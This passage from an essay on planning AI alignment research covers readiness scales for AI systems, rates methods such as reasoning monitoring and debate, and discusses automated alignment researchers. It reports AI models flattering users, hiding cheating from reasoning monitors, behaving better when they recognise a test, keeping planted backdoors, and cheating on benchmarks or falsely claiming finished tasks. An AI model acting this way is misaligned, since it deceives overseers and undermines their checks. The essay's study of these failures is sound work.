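A system has to reach a minimum on all five before it can advance. In ordinary TRL assessments, a good field trial can raise a system's level even if nobody has looked at its training data.

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) report in *RAIL* that Browne and colleagues interviewed people described only as defence experts, who considered the TRL ineffective for AI. Browne and colleagues then scored hypothetical AI systems on the five criteria. Many had high TRLs but fell short on these criteria, and according to Vasquez and colleagues, some commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as AIRL 1.

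The two scores can be so far apart because of the minimums. A chatbot that a company has sold to office workers for years could earn TRL 9 for its record in daily use. If an army then wanted to use it for planning missions, the chatbot might have no tests against the rules of engagement, no suitable data and no trained operators, so it would stay at the bottom of the AIRL scale. The exercise used hypothetical systems, so it shows how the scale works but not how often real products have this problem.

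The alignment criterion is the hardest of the five to apply. Browne and Bailey suggest testing a system in many scenarios and failing it if it ever takes or recommends a forbidden action. They accept that complete assurance is probably impossible, so a pass would mean extensive testing had found no violation of certain constraints.

A little statistics shows what such a pass is worth. If a system gets through n independent scenarios without a violation, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its true violation rate is below about

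3 / n.

After 1,000 scenarios without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.3 percent, which would still allow 300 violations in 100,000 uses. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. It would not hold for a system that could recognise a test and behave better during it.

Browne and Bailey say that a low score on alignment should stop deployment until someone fixes the problem. But they would let commanders with an urgent need deploy a system that only partly met a criterion, as long as the commanders knew about the shortfall and planned for it. The rule is still useful with this exception because someone has to make the exception openly, though competing AI companies might often decide that their needs are urgent.

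The defence scale also uses "alignment" more narrowly than alignment research does, to mean agreement with command intent. In one of Browne and Bailey's examples, a munition that circles while looking for a target must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires. They restrict their framework to systems that do specific tasks under human supervision, and exclude artificial general intelligence. The scale therefore gives little guidance on supervising a system more capable than its commanders.

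### RAIL, an automatic classifier

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so it would help if software could do some of the rating. Vasquez and colleagues built RAIL, a classifier made of several language models, to rate an AI project from a written description. Their scale is also called AIRL, but it is a different scale. Its nine levels depend mainly on where the system was tested, from the laboratory to live operation. Level 9 also requires ongoing monitoring.

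One language model reads the description and proposes a level, ℓ, from the evidence in it. Six others each look for a single kind of weakness: an unclear purpose, missing data, poor data, legal problems with the data, missing expert knowledge, or an unsuitable algorithm. Each returns a cap, c, of 9 if it finds no weakness, or 6 or 4 if it does. An ordinary program then takes the lowest number:

ℓ* = min(ℓ, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅, c₆, ρ).

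The last term, ρ, is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field, and 9 otherwise. A final model reviews the result and can lower it but not raise it. When one student put an image-analysis model online, for example, the evidence suggested level 7, but a cap reduced the rating to 4.

Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one institution in Mexico. They compared it with three simpler setups, each using the same language model alone to rate the theses on a different scale.

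| Scale and method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRL, one model | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| European Commission's version of TRL for AI, one model | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Vasquez and colleagues' AIRL, one model | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Vasquez and colleagues' AIRL, full RAIL panel | 4.5 | 3–5 |

Nobody knows how accurate these ratings are, because no experts had rated the theses. Vasquez and colleagues think the 6.2 is too high, since student projects rarely end one step from deployment. That is plausible, but a test of ten theses with one language model is too small to settle it. Vasquez and colleagues also describe another group's earlier chatbot, which matched experts' ratings for four of eight prototypes and was one level off for another three. An error of one level may not matter in a survey of a field, but it could decide whether a product passes a gate.

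The choice of scale made a large difference. One thesis, on detecting tomatoes, received a 7 on the European version and a 4 from RAIL, which had found a passage describing the test data as unbalanced. A company free to choose its own scale could therefore pick one that gave it a higher score. For a gate to work, everyone would have to agree on the scale and the required evidence before seeing any scores.

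### Four methods rated against present models

All these scales rate AI products or their components. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) extends this to prompts, the written instructions people give a model. An alignment method is harder to rate because developers use it on many models and for several purposes. Vasquez and colleagues similarly note that an AI technology can be mature in a narrow use while its general form is still basic research. An assessor has to state what the method is supposed to do, and for which models, before giving it a level.

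The ratings below are only an illustration. They use the nine standard TRLs to rate four methods as applied to large language models of the kind companies now sell. All four could score lower for much more capable models. Where the evidence falls between two levels, the table gives the lower one, which is also RAIL's rule. A real assessment would need a panel of independent experts with access to the companies' test reports.

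| Method | What it has to do | Illustrative TRL | What the next level would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Make a chatbot helpful and get it to refuse most harmful requests | 9 | There is no higher level; a harder purpose, such as preventing deception, would need its own rating |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Detect cheating or deception from the text a model writes while working on a task | 7 | TRL 8: a stated limit on missed cases, which the finished monitor meets while outside testers try to evade it |
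| Interpretability in pre-release assessments | Reveal hidden goals or concealed behaviour before release | 5 | TRL 6: a complete audit that finds problems planted in a near-final model, with a known success rate |
| Debate | Train a model to answer honestly when people cannot check its answers | 3 | TRL 4: a working prototype, trained through debate on a full-scale problem whose answers the researchers know |

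Training on human preferences has the longest record. Developers have used it since 2022 in chatbots that hundreds of millions of people now use. But in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The usual tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. A technology at TRL 9 can fail after a change, which is why Lavin and colleagues would send the changed system back to level 7.

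The same method would score much lower for preventing deception. CeSIA calls it fragile and says it would not remove deception from a model that had learned to deceive during training. CeSIA cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately gave models a hidden bad behaviour, which then survived safety training.

How much this matters depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) describes scenarios ranging from very easy to impossible. In an easy scenario, preference training might be nearly enough on its own. In a hard one, its TRL of 9 would still be accurate but would offer little reassurance.

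Monitoring written reasoning is possible because many recent models work through a problem in text before they answer. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported using one model to read another's reasoning during training on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 percent of certain systematic attempts to cheat on the tests, compared with 60 percent when it was given only the model's actions. TRL 7 seems fair because the monitor was used in the training of an advanced model, the setting where a developer would want to use it.

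Other results from 2025 suggest why it should not score higher. When the OpenAI researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without saying so. Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and found that their model Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint only about a quarter of the time. For TRL 8, a developer would therefore have to show how often the monitor misses something important, including when the model leaves its real reasons out of the text.

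Interpretability has a good laboratory result. In March 2025, Anthropic described an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The exercise does not show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also used other methods, such as searching the training data.

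The method moved closer to real use in September 2025, when Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Researchers found patterns of activity associated with the model recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This finding supports TRL 5 because it came from a real product. But the researchers didn't know in advance what problems the model had, so they couldn't tell how many the audit had missed. They could measure this by planting known problems in a copy of a near-final model.

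Debate has a proof of concept. In experiments that Akbir Khan and colleagues published in 2024, two language models argued over questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate. But the critical function is training a model to be honest, and these debaters had not been trained against each other. The safety case sketch from Buhl and colleagues adds analysis but leaves large gaps in the evidence.

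That combination of analysis and early experiments fits TRL 3. For debate to reach TRL 4, researchers would have to use it to train a model on a hard problem, such as finding errors in a large body of code, where they knew the answers and the judge did not. They would also have to train one debater hard to win with false arguments, and show that the honest debater still tended to win.

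## The case that the parts of the problem are not yet known

An assessor cannot assign a readiness level to an alignment method that nobody has invented, and a planner cannot list it in a work breakdown structure. Some alignment researchers think the most important part is still missing, and that a breakdown drawn up today would look complete when it isn't.

### A field before its first paradigm

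These researchers often borrow the term "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn thought that a mature science normally works within a paradigm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm gives scientists puzzles to solve and the tools for solving them. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools disagree about what they are studying.

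Kuhn's example is optics before Newton, when some schools thought that light consisted of particles coming from objects and another thought that the eye gave something off. A planner from the latter school might have put "measure what the eye emits" into a work breakdown structure. The work package would have looked reasonable at the time, but good management could not have made it useful.

*Pre-paradigmatic*, by the research group Dovetail, uses its title term to mean that researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. It applies the term to alignment, and particularly to Dovetail's own area, agent foundations, which is the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Researchers do broadly agree on which phenomena need explaining, so many of Dovetail's projects try to find definitions. Such a project is awkward to put in a WBS because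 nobody can say in advance what a finished definition has to contain.

Kuhn's account allows a field to make progress before it settles its concepts. In Kuhn's view, a school wins by solving a few problems that its rivals also consider pressing. Alignment researchers could therefore look for problems that several camps care about and try to solve them, each in their own way. Philosophers also dispute how well Kuhn's pattern fits science in general. Moreover, alignment research is partly an attempt to build something, and engineers have often built things before anyone had a good theory of them. So the label alone does not rule out a work breakdown structure.

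### The argument in steps

The case against a breakdown can do without Kuhn:

1. A WBS must cover the whole scope of the project.
2. To know that it covers the scope, planners must know what a solution looks like.
3. Nobody knows what a solution looks like for AI systems far more capable than people.
4. So any WBS for alignment today is a list of known topics with the central item missing.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. The premises show that nobody can check whether the list is complete, but it could be complete by luck or lack only something minor. Somebody has to say what the central item is to show that it is missing.

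### The part that Soares thinks is missing

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, gives the most detailed answer in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities begin to carry over rapidly to many new areas but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. He compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants but produced people who invented birth control.

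Soares goes through the plans of about a dozen researchers and asks whether each plan would keep a system pointed at the intended goal through such a change. His benchmark is the deliberately simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define, as carbon atoms in a particular lattice, and the system would not even have to accept correction from people. Soares thinks we have basically no idea how to build a system that would keep pursuing this goal after the change.

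One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that this plan includes the whole diamond problem and adds a harder one, because truthfulness is much more difficult to define than diamond. A definition would have to settle, for instance, what counts as manipulation and what counts as a harmless omission.

Another plan, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is to train a second system to report what the first one knows, so that developers can catch deception early and train it away. Soares sees two ways for this to fail. The first system may gain new abilities by some route other than training, as people gained most of theirs through culture, and further training may then not correct it quickly enough. Its concepts may also change so much that the second system can no longer interpret them. If the second system becomes more capable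 to keep up, developers have to keep it honest too, which returns them to the first plan.

Soares does endorse interpretability research, although he thinks it would solve the hard problem only if it succeeded far beyond its current aims. John Wentworth works on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would arrive at many of the same concepts. Soares thinks this work addresses the real problem but doubts that it will succeed. He considers the problem "normally hard" but says it gets very little effort.

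This test is useful, but Soares's verdicts are less secure. He argues mostly with imaginary versions of other researchers, which he warns may be unfair to them, and he gives his view of the field without the full arguments behind it. His verdicts also depend heavily on the sharp left turn, so someone who expects abilities and good behaviour to improve together will find far fewer of these plans irrelevant.

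Soares can describe the supposedly missing item, so a planner could add a branch called "keep a system's goals stable as its abilities grow". But nobody knows how to divide that branch into work packages or what test would show that it was finished. It lacks even the early requirements and design concepts that GAO would accept. A fairer conclusion would be that planners can name the central item but can't yet specify the work under it.

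Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2022 that the field had no plan. In 2025 he and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on its companion site, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* (2025), calls for an internationally coordinated halt to the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The page assumes the danger, so it isn't further evidence that technical plans fail, but it shows what follows for planning if they do. A halt would need experts on making chips, building datacentres and monitoring other countries' compliance, and a project manager could draw up a WBS for much of that, though the politics would be harder to schedule.

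### Why the known topics may be a biased sample

Planners who started a work breakdown structure today would probably begin with what researchers already work on. John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that this selection is badly skewed. He compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

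Wentworth's main explanation involves no bad faith. His example is two researchers, Alice and Bob, who enter the field together. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another kind of work. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but not whether it matters.

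To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 people join, half working on a hard central problem and half on easier ones. Each year, 80 percent of the first group give up, but only 20 percent of the second. After two years, 2 people are left on the hard problem and 32 on the easier ones, so about 94 percent of the remaining researchers work on easier problems, even though the group was evenly divided at the start.

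The second, less charitable explanation is that researchers turn to easier problems when they can't see how to start on the hard ones. Wentworth describes a researcher, Carol, who notices that a capable AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to do without reliable sensors, sees no way to start, and goes back to something easier. Later she justifies the choice, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term systems. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see how to start.

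Wentworth says he takes the streetlight claim as given and is only trying to explain it. He also accepts that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones, since his selection effect would operate either way. One later reviewer said that much of the supposed streetlighting was sensible prioritisation by tractability, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people entering a major training programme. The selection effect is still a good reason not to treat a list of popular research topics as a list of the problem's parts, though we can't use it to work out how many parts are missing.

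### Whether a partial solution is worth having

The 100 percent rule matters most if an incomplete solution is worthless. Johannes C. Mayer assumes something close to this in *Focus on the Hardest Part First*. In his example, solving problems A, B and C would solve alignment. If C is impossible, the time spent on A is wasted, and a team may not notice for years because A is enjoyable and keeps producing results. Mayer advises starting with C, unless work on A would help with C or show whether C is feasible.

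The advice can be made more exact. Take just two problems, and suppose that the team stops as soon as one fails. A takes a months and succeeds with probability p, while C takes c months and succeeds with probability q. The expected length of the work is

a + p × c months if the team starts with A, and

c + q × a months if it starts with C.

Starting with C is quicker when

(1 − q) / c > (1 − p) / a.

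The team should start with the problem that has the higher chance of failure per month of work. If A takes 12 months and is certain to succeed, and C takes 6 months and has a 20 percent chance of success, the work takes 18 months if the team starts with A and 8.4 on average if it starts with C. But if A takes one month and has a 90 percent chance of success, and C takes 24 months and has a 20 percent chance, the team should start with A, although C is much more likely to fail. "Hardest first" is therefore good advice only when the team can find out fairly quickly whether the hard part is feasible, and nobody knows whether that is true of Soares's problem.

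A reader objected to the assumption that A is worthless without C, using the example of a company that runs a childcare booking app. The company has to balance its marketing between parents and daycares (A), check that providers have licences (B), and make sure every user always sees correct availability, even offline (C). C conflicts with a known theorem that a system cannot both stay available everywhere and guarantee that everyone sees the same data when the connection between its parts breaks. The company should still do A and B, because connections seldom break and an occasional wrong booking is tolerable.

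The reader suggested asking three questions before working on the hardest part. Can anyone solve the whole problem, even in principle? Could you get most of the value without the hardest part? And can you check with little effort whether your approaches to the easier parts will work?

Mayer answered that a company can earn a bit more money by solving a bit more of its problem, whereas an AI system built on a 90 percent understanding of alignment would still kill everyone. The reader thought this was an open question, and that the disagreement might depend on whether a single self-improving AI system could take control of the world. If one could, one missing part might be fatal. If many systems of similar ability keep each other and their developers in check, partial solutions could prevent a lot of harm, and a WBS with a known gap would still be worth following.

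Mayer and the reader also disagreed about what the parts of alignment were. The reader proposed finding out what a model has learned about the world, measuring how far an input differs from its training data, and solving the principal-agent problem, which is how to get somebody acting on your behalf to serve your interests. Mayer objected that the last item was more or less the whole of alignment, so the list hadn't divided the problem. The reader agreed that solving it would solve most of alignment, but doubted that a full solution existed, given how much of the world economy already goes into limiting the damage from untrustworthy agents.

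Mayer suggests breaking the problem into a tree of tasks. Researchers would keep splitting large tasks until they can see how to do each one, and at each step they should split the hardest branch next. This is close to a WBS, except that it directs planning effort to the branch planners would be most tempted to postpone.

### Working backwards from a candidate

Planners may be able to divide the work without knowing the true solution. They can start from a candidate, as UK AISI did with debate. AISI's alignment team says the field now has "many well-defined problems" and that the situation is better than it was a few years ago, for other agendas as well as debate.

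That is a good answer to anyone who thinks researchers cannot yet state any part of alignment precisely. It is weaker evidence that the parts together cover the whole problem. A breakdown of debate does so only if debate would be enough to solve the problem, and the debate sketch leaves out the systems Soares worries about, which are probably the most dangerous.

### How the breakdown changes with difficulty

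Whether anyone knows what a solution looks like depends on how hard alignment is. Martin sets out ten levels of difficulty, each defined by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world. The last column below adds what a WBS would need at each level.

| Level | What would be enough | Main new work in a WBS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training; models follow the common-sense meaning of instructions | Sensible training goals, and protection against misuse |
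| 2 | Training on human feedback | Feedback on a wide range of unusual situations |
| 3 | Adding feedback from AI systems that imitate human judgement | Written principles and checks on the AI feedback |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise work that people cannot check unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight improved by AI research assistants | Ways to verify the assistants' research |
| 6 | Oversight that uses advanced interpretability | Tools that detect deception inside a model |
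| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Secure containment, and experiments on how misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how models generalise | Unknown |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning | Unknown |
| 10 | Nothing; alignment is impossible | No alignment work would succeed |

Martin places important breaks after levels 3 and 7. After level 3, good behaviour in tests is no longer enough, because a capable system that gets perfect marks from human judges may have learned to tell them what they want to hear. The break after level 7 is Soares's sharp left turn, when experiments on weaker or contained systems stop being informative. The claim that nobody knows what a solution looks like is about right beyond that point, but it seems too strong for the earlier levels, where a planner can at least name the work.

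In 2023 Martin placed the techniques that companies used between levels 2 and 3, with substantial research on levels 4 to 6. The order of the levels is a personal judgement, and Martin expects some steps to be much bigger than others. Nobody knows the true level of difficulty. Suppose a planner gives a 30 percent chance to levels 1 to 3, 50 percent to levels 4 to 7 and 20 percent to the rest. A work breakdown structure that covers levels 1 to 7 then has at most an 80 percent chance of covering the scope, however well the planner manages the work in it.

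Whether a work package helps or harms can also depend on how difficult alignment is. Martin points out that a technique too weak for the actual difficulty level may still make a system look aligned, while making it more capable and easier to sell. Better human feedback would be valuable at level 2 but could hide deception at level 6. An ordinary WBS has nowhere to record that finishing an item might leave the project worse off.

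The level also depends on what the project is meant to deliver. Martin describes one standard on which a technique must keep working however capable AI becomes, and another on which it only has to align a system that could then reduce the remaining risk, for instance by doing alignment research. Planners who choose the second standard have a smaller scope and may be able to stop at a lower level, but they then rely on the AI system to find the missing parts.

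### An inventory of the field

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety* (December 2025) is the nearest thing to a list of what alignment researchers do. It organises about 800 links into research agendas. The section on black-box safety, which covers methods for understanding and controlling a model's behaviour, alone has about 20 agendas. They range from filtering dangerous material out of training data to studying how stories about AI affect models trained on them.

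These agendas do share some structure. Arb Research labels most of them by their general approach, the scenario they are meant for, and the problems they address from a standard list of alignment problems. About half of the black-box agendas target an average scenario, and about a third target a pessimistic one. Only AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of models that may be working against their developers, targets the worst case. At least nine address the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify.

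A WBS needs more than this, because nine agendas that address the same problem may overlap and still leave most of it unsolved. Arb Research describes part of the list as "things people happen to be doing, rather than a normative taxonomy", and says the section on looking inside models isn't conceptually clean either. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. They admit that they mostly capture work on problems people can already write papers about, which is the bias one would expect from Wentworth's argument.

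The largest effort in the inventory, iterative alignment, depends on several optimistic assumptions. It involves repeatedly adjusting models to improve their outputs, and Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on it. The reviewers say the reasoning behind this work assumes, among other things, that progress is generally smooth, that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that they learn roughly human concepts. These assumptions could easily fail together, which would make hundreds of people's work less useful.

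Researchers disagree about how many people work on the central problem. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, in *PSA* (June 2026), wrote that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligence. They could name only a few groups, including the Alignment Research Center and parts of Google DeepMind, and they classed most other safety work as indirect. One reply put the number doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, counting people who study oversight, interpretability and honesty in existing models. Nguyen and Barnett later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and said they were not confident about where to draw the line. The two sides mostly agreed on who was doing what but disagreed about which work belonged to the problem. A planner would have to settle that before applying the 100 percent rule.

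### Learning from a wrong breakdown

An incomplete breakdown can still help people find what it lacks. One member of UK AISI's team said that writing the debate sketch had made exploration hacking look like a larger share of the problem than before. *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* similarly argues that people learn which obstacles keep coming back by watching bad ideas fail. But it adds that alignment researchers can already recognise the main obstacles, so more bad ideas would teach them little.

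A researcher who read Nguyen and Barnett's post tried the exercise on the whole field. He listed about a dozen open problems, restated each as a claim that could be true or false, and charted which claims depended on which. This forced him to split some problems. Corrigibility, which means that a system keeps accepting correction, became two claims because a system could pass its official checks while something else bypassed them. After criticism he revised the chart and dropped what had looked like an independent route to a solution. A reader who checked his computer-verified proofs about debate found that some were trivial inequalities with impressive names. Other people could find the errors in his first version because he had written it down precisely.

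People could find the gaps behind these corrections by argument or by experiments on existing systems. Soares doubts that the most important gap can be found that way. When people tell him they will change their minds if aligning language models proves unexpectedly difficult, he answers that his view does not predict much more warning than we already have. If he is right, researchers could spend years completing every package in a WBS and discover what was missing only when a much more capable system stopped behaving as its tests had suggested.

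## The case for planning only the next step

Soares's doubts concern AI systems far more capable than today's. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed leaving those systems for later. Leike argued that instead of solving alignment once and for all, researchers can aim for the less ambitious goal of building an AI system that helps them find better alignment techniques. Start-ups use the term "minimal viable product" (MVP) for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Leike later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which set out to build a system of this kind.

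Project managers do something similar in rolling wave planning, where they plan the next few months in detail and the rest of the project in outline. Leike's approach differs in leaving most of the later plan blank, because he expects AI systems to help fill it in.

### An easier target

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines an alignment MVP as AI labour that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that people who could build a safe superintelligence unaided could also build an alignment MVP, because the MVP is no harder to build. But people might be able to build the MVP and still need its help to build a safe superintelligence.

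Working with an MVP should also save time. AI systems may soon speed up the development of more capable AI. Safety research would then fall behind if it still depended on a few human experts.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) criticises this approach but clearly describes how it would continue. The first generation of AI agents must already be trustworthy. Each generation then works with people to align the next one. Together they estimate the chance that the new agents are secretly pursuing goals of their own, and if it is low enough, the new agents join the research team.

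The risks accumulate from one generation to the next. If each handover has a 95 percent chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row all go well is about 60 percent. At 99 percent each, it is about 90 percent. Smaller jumps in ability should make each handover safer, but developers then need more handovers to reach the same level.

### How developers plan the next step

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a procedure for a single generation of models. Developers train a model and audit it at several points, using about six methods, such as interpretability and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They continue until the warning signs stop, or until repeated failures convince them that they need another plan. After release they keep monitoring the model, and if they see a serious warning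 sign, they go back to look for its cause.

Anthropic is betting that this loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model which gets through is very likely to be aligned. These two bets are connected. Let a be the chance that one round of training produces an aligned model, and m the chance that the audits miss a misaligned one. If aligned models always pass, and the developers stop at the first pass, the chance that they end up with a misaligned model is

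(1 − a)m / (a + (1 − a)m).

Suppose the audits miss 1 percent of misaligned models. If half of all training attempts succeed, the developers need about two attempts and have a 1 percent chance of ending up with a misaligned model. If only 5 percent of attempts succeed, they need about 17, and the chance rises to 16 percent with the same audits. A long run of failures should therefore make developers more suspicious of the model that finally passes.

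The formula also treats m as fixed, which is optimistic. Anthropic warns that every round puts some selection pressure on the audits, because developers keep changing the training until the audits find nothing. It thinks a full set of excellent audits might keep working for thousands of rounds, but that a company with only two or three could fail after a handful.

In support of the plan, Anthropic reported that it had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. Such a case would be hard to notice, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic also limits the plan to early systems of roughly human ability. It expects developers to understand these about as well as they understand today's machine learning, and much less well than aerospace engineers understand aircraft. It expects both bets to start failing for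 substantially superhuman systems, and hopes that AI researchers will have found something better by then.

Google DeepMind has moved toward a similar approach. Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposed training the model to be aligned, and using monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if that fails. The researchers assumed that AI would improve without large sudden jumps, which would give developers a chance to test each defence before they depend on it.

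Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that DeepMind's safety team is now "fully in the midgame". The team used to prefer ideas that might work for superintelligence, and avoided the day-to-day problems of DeepMind's Gemini models because it considered them a poor guide to future risks. It now thinks current models are probably similar to the ones that will substantially speed up AI research, so it works on aligning Gemini directly.

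One of the team's changes of course shows why a long plan can be a liability. In 2024 its interpretability researchers focused on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's activity into simpler features. After mostly negative results on several practical tasks, they moved most of their effort elsewhere. A five-year WBS drawn up in 2024 might have had a whole branch for sparse autoencoders.

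The team still writes plans, and Shah and Farquhar say these have been very useful for organising its work. One is a roadmap for controlling agents, which the team published partly because future models may stop reasoning in readable text. The team currently relies on reading the text that models write while they reason.

Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate and became UK AISI's chief scientist, also prefers several approaches to one plan. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he describes a future research programme as a portfolio of bets, none of which is "all that likely to work". A portfolio may need only one bet to succeed, whereas a project planned with a WBS normally needs all its work packages. If five independent bets each have a 15 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56 percent. That chance would be lower if the bets shared an assumption that turned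 out to be false.

### What AI researchers can be asked to do

Researchers with an alignment MVP still need to divide the problem, because AI agents are much better at some kinds of research than others. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge the results.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
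| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematical checks | Testing whether penalising bad reasoning removes the bad behaviour or only hides it |
| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | Working out which dangers a safety case must cover |

Carlsmith expects AI systems to take over the kinds of research that people can check, and worries most about conceptual research, where experts disagree for decades. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP will mostly require the kinds of experiments researchers already do.

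Two studies from Anthropic show how far agents can get when they have a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), set nine agents to work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. People may face a similar task when they supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered",

PGR = (trained − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

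where "weak" is the weaker model's accuracy, "trained" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after learning from correct ones. If the weak model gets 60 percent right and the ceiling is 80, a method that reaches 75 scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, any gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

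The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and used the changes in score to work out the correct labels. Wen and colleagues concluded that designing evaluations was replacing having and testing ideas as the bottleneck in alignment research.

### Ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests. They used small open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each problem, they chose three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve and kept another hidden from them.

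On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these results with a geometric mean, which is zero if the method makes no progress on any one benchmark. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 percent, but a geometric mean of zero. This made it harder for agents to succeed by exploiting one easy test.

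Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Before each experiment, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a monitor checked the code against the rules. The agent could then train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A method failed if it significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

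The leading method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the improvement did not carry over when agents optimised only one benchmark, so the success depended partly on the choice of tests.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and Chen and colleagues then tested the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent.

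The people could not see their results and try again, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the two results as directly comparable. The agents' result shows that a search that uses few resources and gets constant feedback can beat a good first idea, but not that agents have better ideas. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

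Another experiment came close to what Leike had proposed. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the early Opus model to 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the released version. So a weaker model did much of the measured work of aligning a stronger one, although people had chosen what to measure and the gap in ability was small.

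### Research without a ready answer

Many research questions have no score, so somebody has to judge the agents' work by reading it. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models already write convincing but false proofs and oversell unfinished work, and that such faults seem to get worse on harder tasks. When testers set impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29 percent of samples that it had finished. The testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody knows the right answer to an open research question in advance.

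Agents also have less to build on when nobody has studied a question. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could draw on published work, and mostly did. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one known approach.

Pushing agents towards new ideas had mixed results. For flattery and power-seeking, Chen and colleagues ran extra agents that could use a method only if a model judged it novel enough. On the audits, the novel method for power-seeking did much better than the usual one, but the novel method for flattery did worse.

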